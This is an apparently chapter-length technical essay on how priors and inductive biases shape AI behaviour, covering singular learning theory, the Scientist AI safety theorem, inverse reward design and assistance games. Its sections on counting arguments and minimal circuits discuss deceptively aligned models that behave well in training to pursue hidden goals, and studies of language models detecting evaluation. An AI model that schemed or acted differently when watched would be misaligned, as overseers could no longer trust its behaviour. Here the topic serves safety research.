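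## Trained networks: the initial distribution as a prior

The agents in the last few sections have priors that someone could write down, but nobody writes down a neural network's prior. Developers choose an architecture, set the weights at random and adjust them step by step to reduce a loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). These choices still favour some functions over others. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gives the example of a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape both fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't determine what the network will do if the colours are swapped. In practice, it always classifies by colour. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and it acts as a prior.

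### How random weights favour simple functions

A uniform prior over weights can be far from uniform over functions. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by two weights, a and b, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Its behaviour depends only on the product ab. The probability that ab falls within 0.001 of zero is about 0.0079, while the probability that it falls within 0.001 of 0.5 is about 0.0007. The initial distribution therefore favours functions that output almost zero over functions that roughly halve the input by about 11 to 1, because ab is close to zero whenever either weight is.

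Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this effect. If φ(w) is the prior density of the weights w, the Bayesian evidence for n independent data points is

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) dw

This is the probability that the Bayes mixture over all weights gives to the data. Under some technical conditions,

−log Zₙ = nLₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded error

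Lₙ is the average log loss at the best weights. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the prior mass near those weights shrinks, since the mass within a small loss t of the optimum is roughly t^λ. The multiplicity m makes a smaller correction. In a regular statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller because many weight settings give the same function. For the two-weight network with Gaussian noise, λ is ½, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

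The formula shows when data overrides this preference for simplicity. Suppose one region of weight space has λ = 50, and another has λ = 100 but predicts better by 0.001 nats per example. The simple region has more posterior probability until about 670,000 examples, when 0.001n overtakes 50 log n. If the best weights in both regions make the same predictions, the simple region's lead keeps growing, reaching roughly 10³⁰⁰ to 1 after a million examples. This happens because data also rules out nearby weights, and it rules out a larger share of them in the complex region. If the two solutions differ on what is safe, more training data of the same kind only strengthens the initial preference for the simple one.

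### A link to the universal prior

The universal prior also favours simplicity, but it counts bits of code. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* connects the two measures by constructing one program that draws weights from a network's prior, to more digits as it goes on, and generates data from them. At step t, rounding the weights changes the log probability of the next data point by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability for any data is always within a factor of about 5.2 of Zₙ. The universal prior gives this program some weight, and so

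−log M(data) ≤ −log Zₙ + constant

where M is the universal prior's probability for the data. The constant covers the description of the model and does not grow with n. The learning coefficient therefore appears in a bound on description length.

The bound shows only that data with high probability under a Bayesian neural network also has high probability under the universal prior. The converse may not hold, because a short program may have no simple counterpart among the network's weights. The theorem therefore does not show that networks inherit the universal prior's manipulative hypotheses. It also assumes exact Bayesian averaging over weights, which SGD does not perform.

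### How Bayesian is gradient descent?

SGD produces one network, not a weighted average of many. On the Bayesian reading, the probability that SGD produces a given function is close to the probability that a network drawn at random from the initial distribution computes that function, given that the network fits the training data. Hubinger's talk describes experiments in which Mingard and colleagues compared these two probabilities and found them fairly similar. Hubinger calls this low path dependence, because the route training takes matters little. Another example of low path dependence is grokking, where a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then arrives at the exact algorithm.

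Other evidence suggests that the route training takes matters. Separate runs that fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, and a reinforcement learning set-up can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, the view that the route has little effect on the result, but considered both views plausible. The initial distribution is therefore a useful guide to what training finds, but a safety argument that relies on it has to allow for differences between the two.

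### The Scientist AI and its two priors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes that allowance explicit. It concerns the Scientist AI, a system under development at the nonprofit LawZero. Its predictor estimates the probabilities of statements and is meant to have no goals of its own. The argument involves two distributions that are easy to confuse:

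| | P₀ | μ |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Possible worlds, described by statements and causal models | Possible predictors |
| Where it comes from | The designers' choice of a broad prior that favours short descriptions | The architecture and the random initial weights |
| What it determines | The target posterior Pₙ, after updating on the dataset | How common each kind of predictor is before training |
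| What can go wrong | The target itself is mistaken about harm | Training finds a predictor that departs from the target in a harmful way |

Training is supposed to bring the predictor Q close to Pₙ. The loss is zero only when Q equals Pₙ.

The dataset is contextualised, meaning that each record is marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would learn to repeat the claim. With contextualised data, the pages are evidence only about the people who make the claim.

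Whether the Earth is flat becomes an unobserved variable. When the predictor explains why someone made a claim, it has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour explaining people over imitating them. But the predictor could still treat "X is true" as meaning something like "careful people would accept X". This is another form of the problem of distinguishing actual harm from recorded harm. They argue that actual truth explains measurements and claims from many sources more compactly than acceptance does, but they treat this as a premise to test. They also say that their design only partly solves the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

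### Training without feedback from consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no update may depend on the actual or expected consequences of people using the predictor's answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers. Developers must not reward it for bringing about consequences they like, or choose between saved versions of the network by how well each performed after release. Observations made after release can enter the dataset for a later training run.

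The formal definition uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior P₀ unchanged. Training has to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published prediction, as long as that prediction is between ¼ and ¾. Any prediction in this range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the marker while staying accurate.

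Swapping left and right is one of the allowed relabellings, so an invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at +3 must push it left equally hard at −3. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Requiring invariance does not protect against a goal that stays the same under every relabelling. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the requirement is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

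### The safety theorem

Before releasing an answer, the system applies a guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the estimated log odds of H by α or more, the system withholds it.

A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. A loss band is the set of predictors whose training loss falls within the same narrow interval. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band under μ, and C_bad limits how much training can multiply that share. Theorem 5.26 then says:

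*Fix H, A_safe and the width of the loss bands. Suppose that at every training step, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad times its share under μ, and that training never reaches a set of predictors to which μ gives probability zero. Then at every step,*

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the probabilities within each band, weighted by how likely training is to land in that band. Each of these probabilities is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average is too. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band (R_shell = 10⁻⁹) and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000 (C_bad = 1,000), the overall probability is at most one in a million. If R_shell is instead one in a thousand, the same C_bad gives a bound of 1, which is no guarantee because every probability is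 at most 1.

The proof doesn't use consequence-invariance or realizability. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect C_bad to be small, since training has no direct signal towards dangerous predictors. Realizability supports a separate argument that the predictor will be accurate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the chance of training a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The theorem proves only that the chance is small if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small, and the argument that this product is small is informal.

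### Safe according to the target posterior

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the probability of harm under Pₙ rather than the true probability. Suppose the chance of H is 1% if the system never answers. With the predictor deployed, the chance is 1.1% under Pₙ but 30% in reality. The log odds rise by about 0.1 under Pₙ and by about 3.7 in reality. If A_safe is 0.5, this predictor counts as safe in the theorem.

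Bengio and colleagues chose this standard because it separates the gap between Q and Pₙ, which more computation can narrow, from the gap between Pₙ and the truth, which only better data or a better prior can narrow. Because Pₙ is both the training target and the standard for judging harm, how the predictor generalises after release becomes a question about optimisation. But an error in P₀ then has no effect on the bound, however much harm it leads to.

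This matters if P₀ gives weight to manipulative hypotheses, as a prior based on description length might. The paper replies that a posterior with significant weight on a hidden malicious agent would also assign a higher probability to harm, making the guardrail more cautious. But this holds only for hypotheses that predict the harm the agent would cause, not for one that predicts safety when a false prediction would be most useful to the agent.

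Even a perfect copy of Pₙ might exceed the limit, because small risks add up over many answers, as in the exploding bandit. If 10,000 answers each raise the log odds of harm by 0.001, a one-in-a-million risk could become about 2%. The paper therefore adds the condition that Pₙ itself stays within A_safe over a whole deployment. Under that condition, a simpler argument with no assumption about R_shell or C_bad shows that the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computation. The theorem is needed for the imperfect predictors that training produces before that limit.

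### What could make dangerous predictors common

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors in a loss band made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly call a randomly initialised network a non-agentic starting point, because a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices.

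The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But dangerous predictors are rare in the example almost entirely because it assumes independence, and a network uses the same weights for every reply. If one predictor in 10,000 has a single fault that makes it pass all harmful replies, the share of dangerous predictors is at least one in 10,000, however many replies the harm requires.

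Such a fault can occur without any plan. The guardrail the paper defines depends on the difference between two probabilities of harm, so a predictor that gives the same probability in both cases lets everything through. An untrained network whose outputs are all near 50% does roughly this. The guardrail can therefore fail without a low probability of harm, although the paper suggests that starting near 50% is helpful because a dangerous mistake would require one. An untrained predictor's own answers may be too useless to cause harm, but if it were guarding a capable chatbot, it would approve every harmful reply. R_shell covers every loss band, including the high-loss bands where such predictors are common.

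Training penalises this fault because the design requires safety questions to make up a minimum share of the training objective, but the penalty is small if that share is small. If safety questions make up 1% of the objective and the fault adds half a bit of loss to each, the average loss rises by only 0.005 bits. A predictor could offset that by predicting slightly better on the rest of the objective.

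An appendix to the paper offers a geometric version of the argument. Imagine that the predictors in a band lie on a sphere around Pₙ with d dimensions, and that m of these dimensions matter for harm. A random predictor has an average share m/d of its squared error in the harmful dimensions. The probability that this share exceeds a higher level v is at most

exp(−(d/2) · D)

where D is the relative entropy, in nats, between a coin with bias v and one with bias m/d. Suppose 1% of the dimensions matter for harm and a predictor is dangerous if they contain 2% of its error. With a million dimensions, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. With 1,000 dimensions, it is 14%.

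The argument therefore depends on how many independent ways a predictor can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues take this number, d, to be roughly the number of possible questions, which is astronomically large, but they allow that its effective value may be smaller. A network cannot vary in more independent directions than it has weights, and singular learning theory suggests that the effective number is often far lower. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the bound weakens if harmful errors lie along directions that take up a large volume of the loss band. The bound disappears if errors in the band are so large that an average share of them is enough to cause harm.

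Starting from different weights could also raise the dangerous share. The design specifies random initial weights rather than those of a pre-trained language model, which may already imitate human drives. The paper suggests experiments that start from such a model, but their μ would differ from the one in the safety argument.

Training could also favour coordinated errors, as it did in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. That experiment gives no estimate of C_bad, because it rewarded the wrong answers and measured shares of answers, not of networks. But it shows that shared weights can amplify the kind of consistent error assumed to be rare in the sparsity argument.

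R_shell is hard to measure directly. If λ is 1,000, the share of random networks within 0.01 of the lowest loss is around 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so nobody will find a good predictor by drawing weights at random. Bengio and colleagues propose that researchers search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors and test whether any information available to the optimiser, such as gradients or curvature, helps to identify them. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it, because the search could have missed them. The paper reports no results from such tests.

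### Counting arguments for deception

The question of how many low-loss predictors are dangerous resembles an older dispute about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training because this helps it pursue that goal later. During training it acts like an honest model, so the inductive bias determines which one developers get.

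Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote a version of the argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith. In this version, a non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find one. Carlsmith preferred a hazier version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

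Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues from simplicity that the shortest program that works for a complex enough task may be a powerful optimiser with a very simple goal. Many such optimisers would benefit from being selected, so they would perform well in training, and most simple goals are not the ones people want. Hubinger notes that this argument does not carry over directly to real machine learning.

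A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are two forms of one argument. Suppose programs have 100 bits. A deceptive program needs 50 bits for its machinery and works with any goal in the other 50, so there are 2⁵⁰ deceptive programs. An honest program needs 70 bits because it has to specify the right goal, so there are 2³⁰ honest programs. Deceptive programs outnumber honest ones by 2²⁰ to 1, the same odds a description-length prior gives to a 20-bit difference. But if the deceptive program needed another 25 bits for planning and concealment, honest programs would outnumber deceptive ones by 32 to 1. The conclusion depends on the relative lengths of the two kinds of program, which nobody has measured.

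Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They consider a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and almost every function that gets the 992 right fails on the rest. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, so training can reach functions that fail. These networks often lie close to the good ones that SGD finds.

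They argue that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The answer then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

This objection is sound against counting functions, but weaker against counting weight settings, because simple functions correspond to more of them, as in the two-weight network. An argument based on the initial distribution predicts that networks will generalise, but does not settle whether they will generalise honestly. Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by saying that a network which overfits could do something very simple outside the training set. But that network, unlike a deceptive model, would have to store the answers to the 992 problems. This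 would take about 14,000 bits, which is probably far more than a rule for addition needs.

They also make an objection that doesn't depend on counting. Talk of a model's goal may only summarise its behaviour, in which case the model has no separate slot that could hold a goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice suit. More searching would probably produce a plan that exploits an error in the risk estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a plot to take over the hospital. This is a good reason to doubt that internal search always leads to scheming. Still, a plan that exploits an error in an estimate of harm can be dangerous even if the model isn't scheming.

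The same criticism applies to the sparsity argument for the Scientist AI. In a counting argument, as the 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes it, one expects the more numerous kind of outcome unless there is a strong reason to expect the other. Bengio and colleagues argue this way when they claim that safe predictors are more numerous. Their definition of R_shell uses the actual initial distribution and so avoids the principle of indifference, but the assumptions of independent mistakes and a uniform sphere reintroduce it. Someone who rejects counting as evidence that networks will deceive should be equally wary of using it to argue that they will not.

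Training data can sometimes determine which goal a network learns, even when counting the possible goals can't tell us. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a game-playing agent whose training levels always had a coin at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right and ignore the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the levels fixed this. Another commenter replies that such tests would not remove a capable schemer, because it would collect the coin whenever that helped it pass.

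### Does speed favour honesty?

A deceptive model has to do extra work, such as checking whether it is still in training. This suggests that penalising computation would favour honest models. Hubinger's 2019 post examines whether a minimal circuit, the smallest one that performs a task well enough, could ever be deceptive.

The counterexample builds on the earlier point about speed priors that a fast search can find a slow program. It uses a set of tasks that are quickest to solve by learning, such as classifying an image given a new set of training examples. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well on the whole set searches for a good policy and runs it, and that on one task the search finds a deceptive policy. If the tasks are combined into a single task that presents one of them at random, the smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it is sometimes deceptive.

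The proof holds only if such tasks exist. One commenter doubts that they do, because if the search always arrived at a certain policy, it would be faster to build that policy in. Hubinger answers that a table of stored answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm needs a fixed amount of computation per problem. For example, a general method for finding the lowest point of any convex function is probably faster than looking up the answer. The commenter still expects good shortcuts to be faster than a general search. Another commenter points out that the proof never uses the meaning of deception, so it would work for any property a learned policy might have. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

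Ordinary training may not apply much of this pressure. A standard network of fixed size does the same amount of computation on every input, whatever it has learned, so training penalises extra reasoning only if it takes up capacity that would otherwise reduce the loss. Belrose and Pope expect real networks to be unlikely to become deceptive, for related reasons. They say that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

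Recent experiments weaken the argument about subtle cues. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that language models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and a 2026 study suggesting that they may also be able to detect training. Such models evidently have enough computation to spare for the check that was supposed to slow a deceiver down. But they first learned to imitate human text, and developers then typically trained them further on feedback, so the experiments provide little evidence about how common deception is among randomly initialised networks that happen to predict well.

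## Ways designers choose and test priors

The designers of an assistance agent or a guardrail often have to write down a prior themselves, unlike the developers of a neural network. They can ask experts, apply a general rule for representing ignorance, use data about other people, or take hypotheses from a language model.

### Experts and maximum entropy

In expert elicitation, designers ask an expert for a few numbers, such as a best guess and a likely range, and fit a distribution to the answers. This assumes that the numbers are accurate and that the distribution is also right for values the expert wasn't asked about. Suppose an expert thinks a robot's action is worth about 1, with an even chance that its value lies between 0.33 and 1.67. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 fits these answers and puts the chance of a value below −5 at one in a billion. A Cauchy distribution,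 which has a similar peak but much heavier tails, fits them equally well and puts the chance at 3.6%. Designers can ask about the tail directly, but few experts have any experience of very rare events.

The maximum entropy rule chooses a prior's shape by picking the most spread-out distribution that matches the known facts. Entropy is the measure of spread. If the known facts are a mean and a standard deviation, the rule picks the bell curve. The rule is meant to assume as little as possible, but the bell curve makes extreme outcomes very unlikely, which is a strong assumption. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) point out in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can make an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean 14 million times as likely as the bell curve does.

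The maximum-entropy prior also depends on the parametrisation, the quantity designers choose to describe. Suppose they know only that a person's rationality parameter β is between 0.1 and 10. The maximum-entropy prior over β is then uniform, and the probability that β is below 1 is 9%. The off-switch papers use the reciprocal of β, which has the same range, and a uniform prior over it gives the same event a probability of 91%. In the earlier example of the careful and quick ways of doing a job, a robot inferred the wrong goal if it assumed a β above 0.66, so the choice of parametrisation can matter a great deal. Designers can avoid the problem by measuring entropy relative to a reference distribution, but that reference is itself a prior.

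### Other people and language models

A prior fitted to a population uses the goals of many people to set the starting probabilities for a new user's goals. This assumes that new users resemble earlier ones. An unusual goal starts with a low probability, so someone who has one must provide more evidence before the system serves them well. A wider prior would help this person but, as in the off-switch simulations, could make the system less useful to everyone else.

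Designers can also take a prior from a pretrained language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* with an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR has the deference incentive, but because questions take up the user's time, it simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth that time.

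Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not have a trustworthy prior over intentions. They avoid using the language model's own probabilities because irrelevant features such as typos and text length often affect them. They have the model give verbal scores instead, but these may not behave like probabilities.

In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences without examples and 56% when its prompt included other users' preferences. So population data improved the language model's prior even for new people. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

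The weakness of this approach is that it assigns zero probability to any intention the language model fails to propose. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR considered only five intentions at a time. If all five call for the same action, the expected gain from asking a question is zero, so REVOIR acts without getting the answer that would have revealed the omission.

### Inverse reward design

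A reward function that someone has already written is another source of evidence about goals. A robot normally takes it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as an observation, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The probability that a designer whose true reward is w writes the reward w̃ is

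P(w̃ | w) ∝ e^(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average features, such as steps on grass, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The product w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, and β measures how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards.

To calculate the probability that the designer would write the stated reward, w̃, the robot has to compare it with everything else the designer could have written. Suppose there is only one alternative and β is 1. Under one candidate goal, the stated reward leads to behaviour worth 3 and the alternative to behaviour worth 1, so the designer would write the stated reward 88% of the time. Under a second candidate goal, both lead to equally good behaviour, so the designer would write the stated reward 50% of the time. Observing the stated reward therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by about 1.8.

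The 2017 experiments used a small gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target across dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. This held even when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only the three familiar kinds of terrain.

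The robot did not learn from the stated reward that lava was bad, because the training map had no lava. The lava feature was always zero, so its weight had no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. Suppose that prior is uniform between −1 and 1. The average weight is then zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as neutral and may drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of several reward functions sampled from the posterior, which made it avoid lava. If the prior had allowed only weights between 0 and 1, lava would have been neutral even in the worst case.

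Like other cautious agents, the robot avoids new things that might be good, such as a large pot of gold. Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If the designer sets the features of one action to zero, the robot chooses that action unless an alternative is better under every sampled reward function. In a preliminary comparison, using the average behaviour in the training environment as zero worked best.

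Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method needs a prior that gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wanted. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), likewise assumes that a prior over true rewards is available.

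*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them into one posterior. This helps if one environment contains lava. But the method assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent given the true reward. If the designer overlooks the same thing every time, the robot counts one mistake as several pieces of evidence. The method also plans with the average reward, so it lacks the caution that protected the robot in Lavaland.

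### A prior over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Earlier work on assistance games considered fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Each correct block that either of them places or removes earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

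The prior over goals comes from CraftAssist, a dataset that Gray and colleagues collected by asking study participants to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the houses to fit an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and kept a separate set for testing. At the start of each training game, the program picks a house at random from the training set.

A maximum-entropy prior over blocks would have been useless here, because it would treat each cell as equally likely to contain any of the ten block types, independently of the others. Seeing half a wall would then reveal nothing about the rest. A guess at a hidden cell would lose 0.8 points on average, so the best assistant would build nothing without being shown what to build. The assistant can help under the fitted prior because that prior reflects the walls, floors and roofs of real houses.

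AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far, instead of calculating a posterior by Bayes's rule. It then uses those predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess. The predictions tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the network's approximation of the posterior would have depended on the order of the training games.

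They compared the result with two methods that resemble ordinary language-model training. One imitated people building houses, and the other was then fine-tuned on the actions of an expert human assistant. All three worked with the same simulated builder on test houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
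| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In an earlier comparison with a different simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF pipeline because single actions, such as moving left, are hard to judge.

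Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of help. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero could learn from corrections. For example, after a person removed one block from the top of a wall, it lowered the whole wall.

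These are good results for a fitted prior, but all the test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses. The experiment shows that the assistant can help with new goals of a familiar kind, but it did not test other kinds of goals, such as building a bridge.

### Algorithms with and without a known prior

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees for assistance games under very different assumptions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose an algorithm that requires a prior both players know. It works out how a literal-minded robot would respond to each human move, and then which moves a helpful person would choose for each goal. If every goal has its own moves and using them doesn't reduce the reward, the algorithm finds an optimal strategy about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal. Otherwise it reports that the method does not apply.

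In the block-building example, the exact prior didn't matter when the human was perfectly rational, but it does when the human is fallible. Suppose the literal-minded robot in the calculation has a rationality parameter of 1. For the real robot to finish the right structure, the human's β has to be above about 10 if the robot starts with a probability of 10% on the true goal, and above about 270 if it starts with 1%.

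*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses no prior over preferences. In each round of the game, the human acts on a preference that may have changed since the last round. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and then both see the reward. The assistant learns from the rewards which response works best for each human action.

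Over T rounds, the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a regret term that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree on a code in advance, this term grows roughly as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP.

This guarantee cannot fail because of a bad prior, but it has other demanding conditions. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, the human must follow a matching algorithm, and preferences must not change in response to what the assistant does. Even then, with ten actions for each player and a constant factor of 1, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing for more than 10¹⁴ rounds. The assistant may perform much better than this worst case, but it still learns by trying actions, and a regret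 bound does not rule out a disastrous one.

### Checking predictions

Designers can test a prior by checking what data it predicts. In a prior predictive check, they simulate data from the prior and compare it with real observations. A posterior predictive check does the same after the system has learned. For example, the narrowest prior in the off-switch table gave harm a probability of 0.003%. If the human is rational, there is only about a 0.3% chance that they stop the robot even once in 100 proposals. If they stop it twice, the prior or the model of the human is almost certainly wrong. The trial period in policy mixing is a similar check because it compares a robot's estimates with human orders.

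A model can do well on one test and poorly on another. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders with real people. The model that best predicted individual actions was trained by imitation alone, but it finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. A model that combined imitation with planning was slightly worse at predicting individual actions but finished 75%. Models that combined the two also produced the best assistants.

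A prior that says lava is harmless would also pass any predictive check on Lavaland's training map, which has no lava.

For language models, developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The models in this ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, so they can share errors. Suppose each of five reward models has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their outputs reduces this to 0.45 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.92 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

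The disagreement between members is misleading too, because with that correlation their scores vary around their common error with a standard deviation of only 0.45. A developer who took this as the uncertainty would underestimate the typical error by more than half. Using the lowest score instead of the average helps only if at least one member's score reflects the problem. Separate pretraining runs on different data would probably make the errors less similar, but this is expensive, and the members could still learn the same mistakes from the human comparisons.

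### Recomputing over a class of priors

In robust Bayesian analysis, designers repeat a calculation for every prior in a class and report the lowest and highest results. If every prior in the class leads to the same decision, they don't need to know which one is right. Designers can do this analysis before deployment, whereas agents that plan over sets of hypotheses apply similar caution in each decision.

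In simple cases, a small error in the prior has little effect on the conclusion. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag with one coin that always lands heads and 101 fair coins. Someone draws a coin at random, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 91%, and a person who wrongly believes there are 99 fair coins would also calculate 91%.

For continuous quantities, their brittleness theorem shows that the analysis can become useless. It starts with a family of distributions, a prior over them and a quantity of interest, such as a probability of harm. It then forms a class of priors by letting each distribution in the family move by less than α in total variation distance (the largest change in any event's probability). In the theorem, δ is the precision of the measurements:

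*Suppose that the largest probability any distribution in the family gives to an interval of radius δ tends to zero as δ does. Then for every α > 0, if δ is small enough, and whatever the data and however many observations there are, the posterior estimates across the class extend at least as low as the lowest value and as high as the highest value that the original prior allows.*

If the original prior allows any probability of harm from 0 to 1, priors very close to it can lead to posterior estimates arbitrarily near 0 or 1, and more data does not prevent this.

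Suppose we want to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, ½, and the original prior gives an estimate of ½. We then make a tiny gap around ½ in every distribution except those whose mean is very close to 1, so that the changed distributions give the observation almost no probability. This hardly changes the distributions, but the observation now rules out nearly all of them, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

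One objection is that such neighbourhoods are too permissive, because nobody would have chosen in advance to put the gap exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out robust analysis altogether. They also show that the highest estimate in the class can still rise sharply after the extreme gaps are removed. In one example, it is 0.5 before any data. If every distribution must give the data a probability within a factor of 2 of a reference value, the highest estimate rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. If the limit is instead a factor of 1.1 for each observation, 20 observations raise it to 0.98.

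A related paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), remarks that this brittleness is more general and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

The reply shows that small changes to a model can matter, but not that designers have to consider all of them. Designers can keep the probabilities each hypothesis assigns to the data fixed and let the prior weight of each hypothesis change by at most a factor of c. Posterior odds then change by at most a factor of c², however much data there is. With c = 2, a 1% posterior probability of harm stays between about 0.25% and 3.9%. This bound is useful if designers trust those fixed probabilities and doubt only the prior weights.

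When a class of priors is narrow enough to give stable answers, a hypothesis with zero weight under one prior has zero weight under all of them. Testing only those priors can therefore miss a failure of realizability, in which the prior excludes the truth. Owhadi and colleagues note that in a wider class, a prior that excludes the truth is arbitrarily close to one that gives it a tiny weight.

### A worked check

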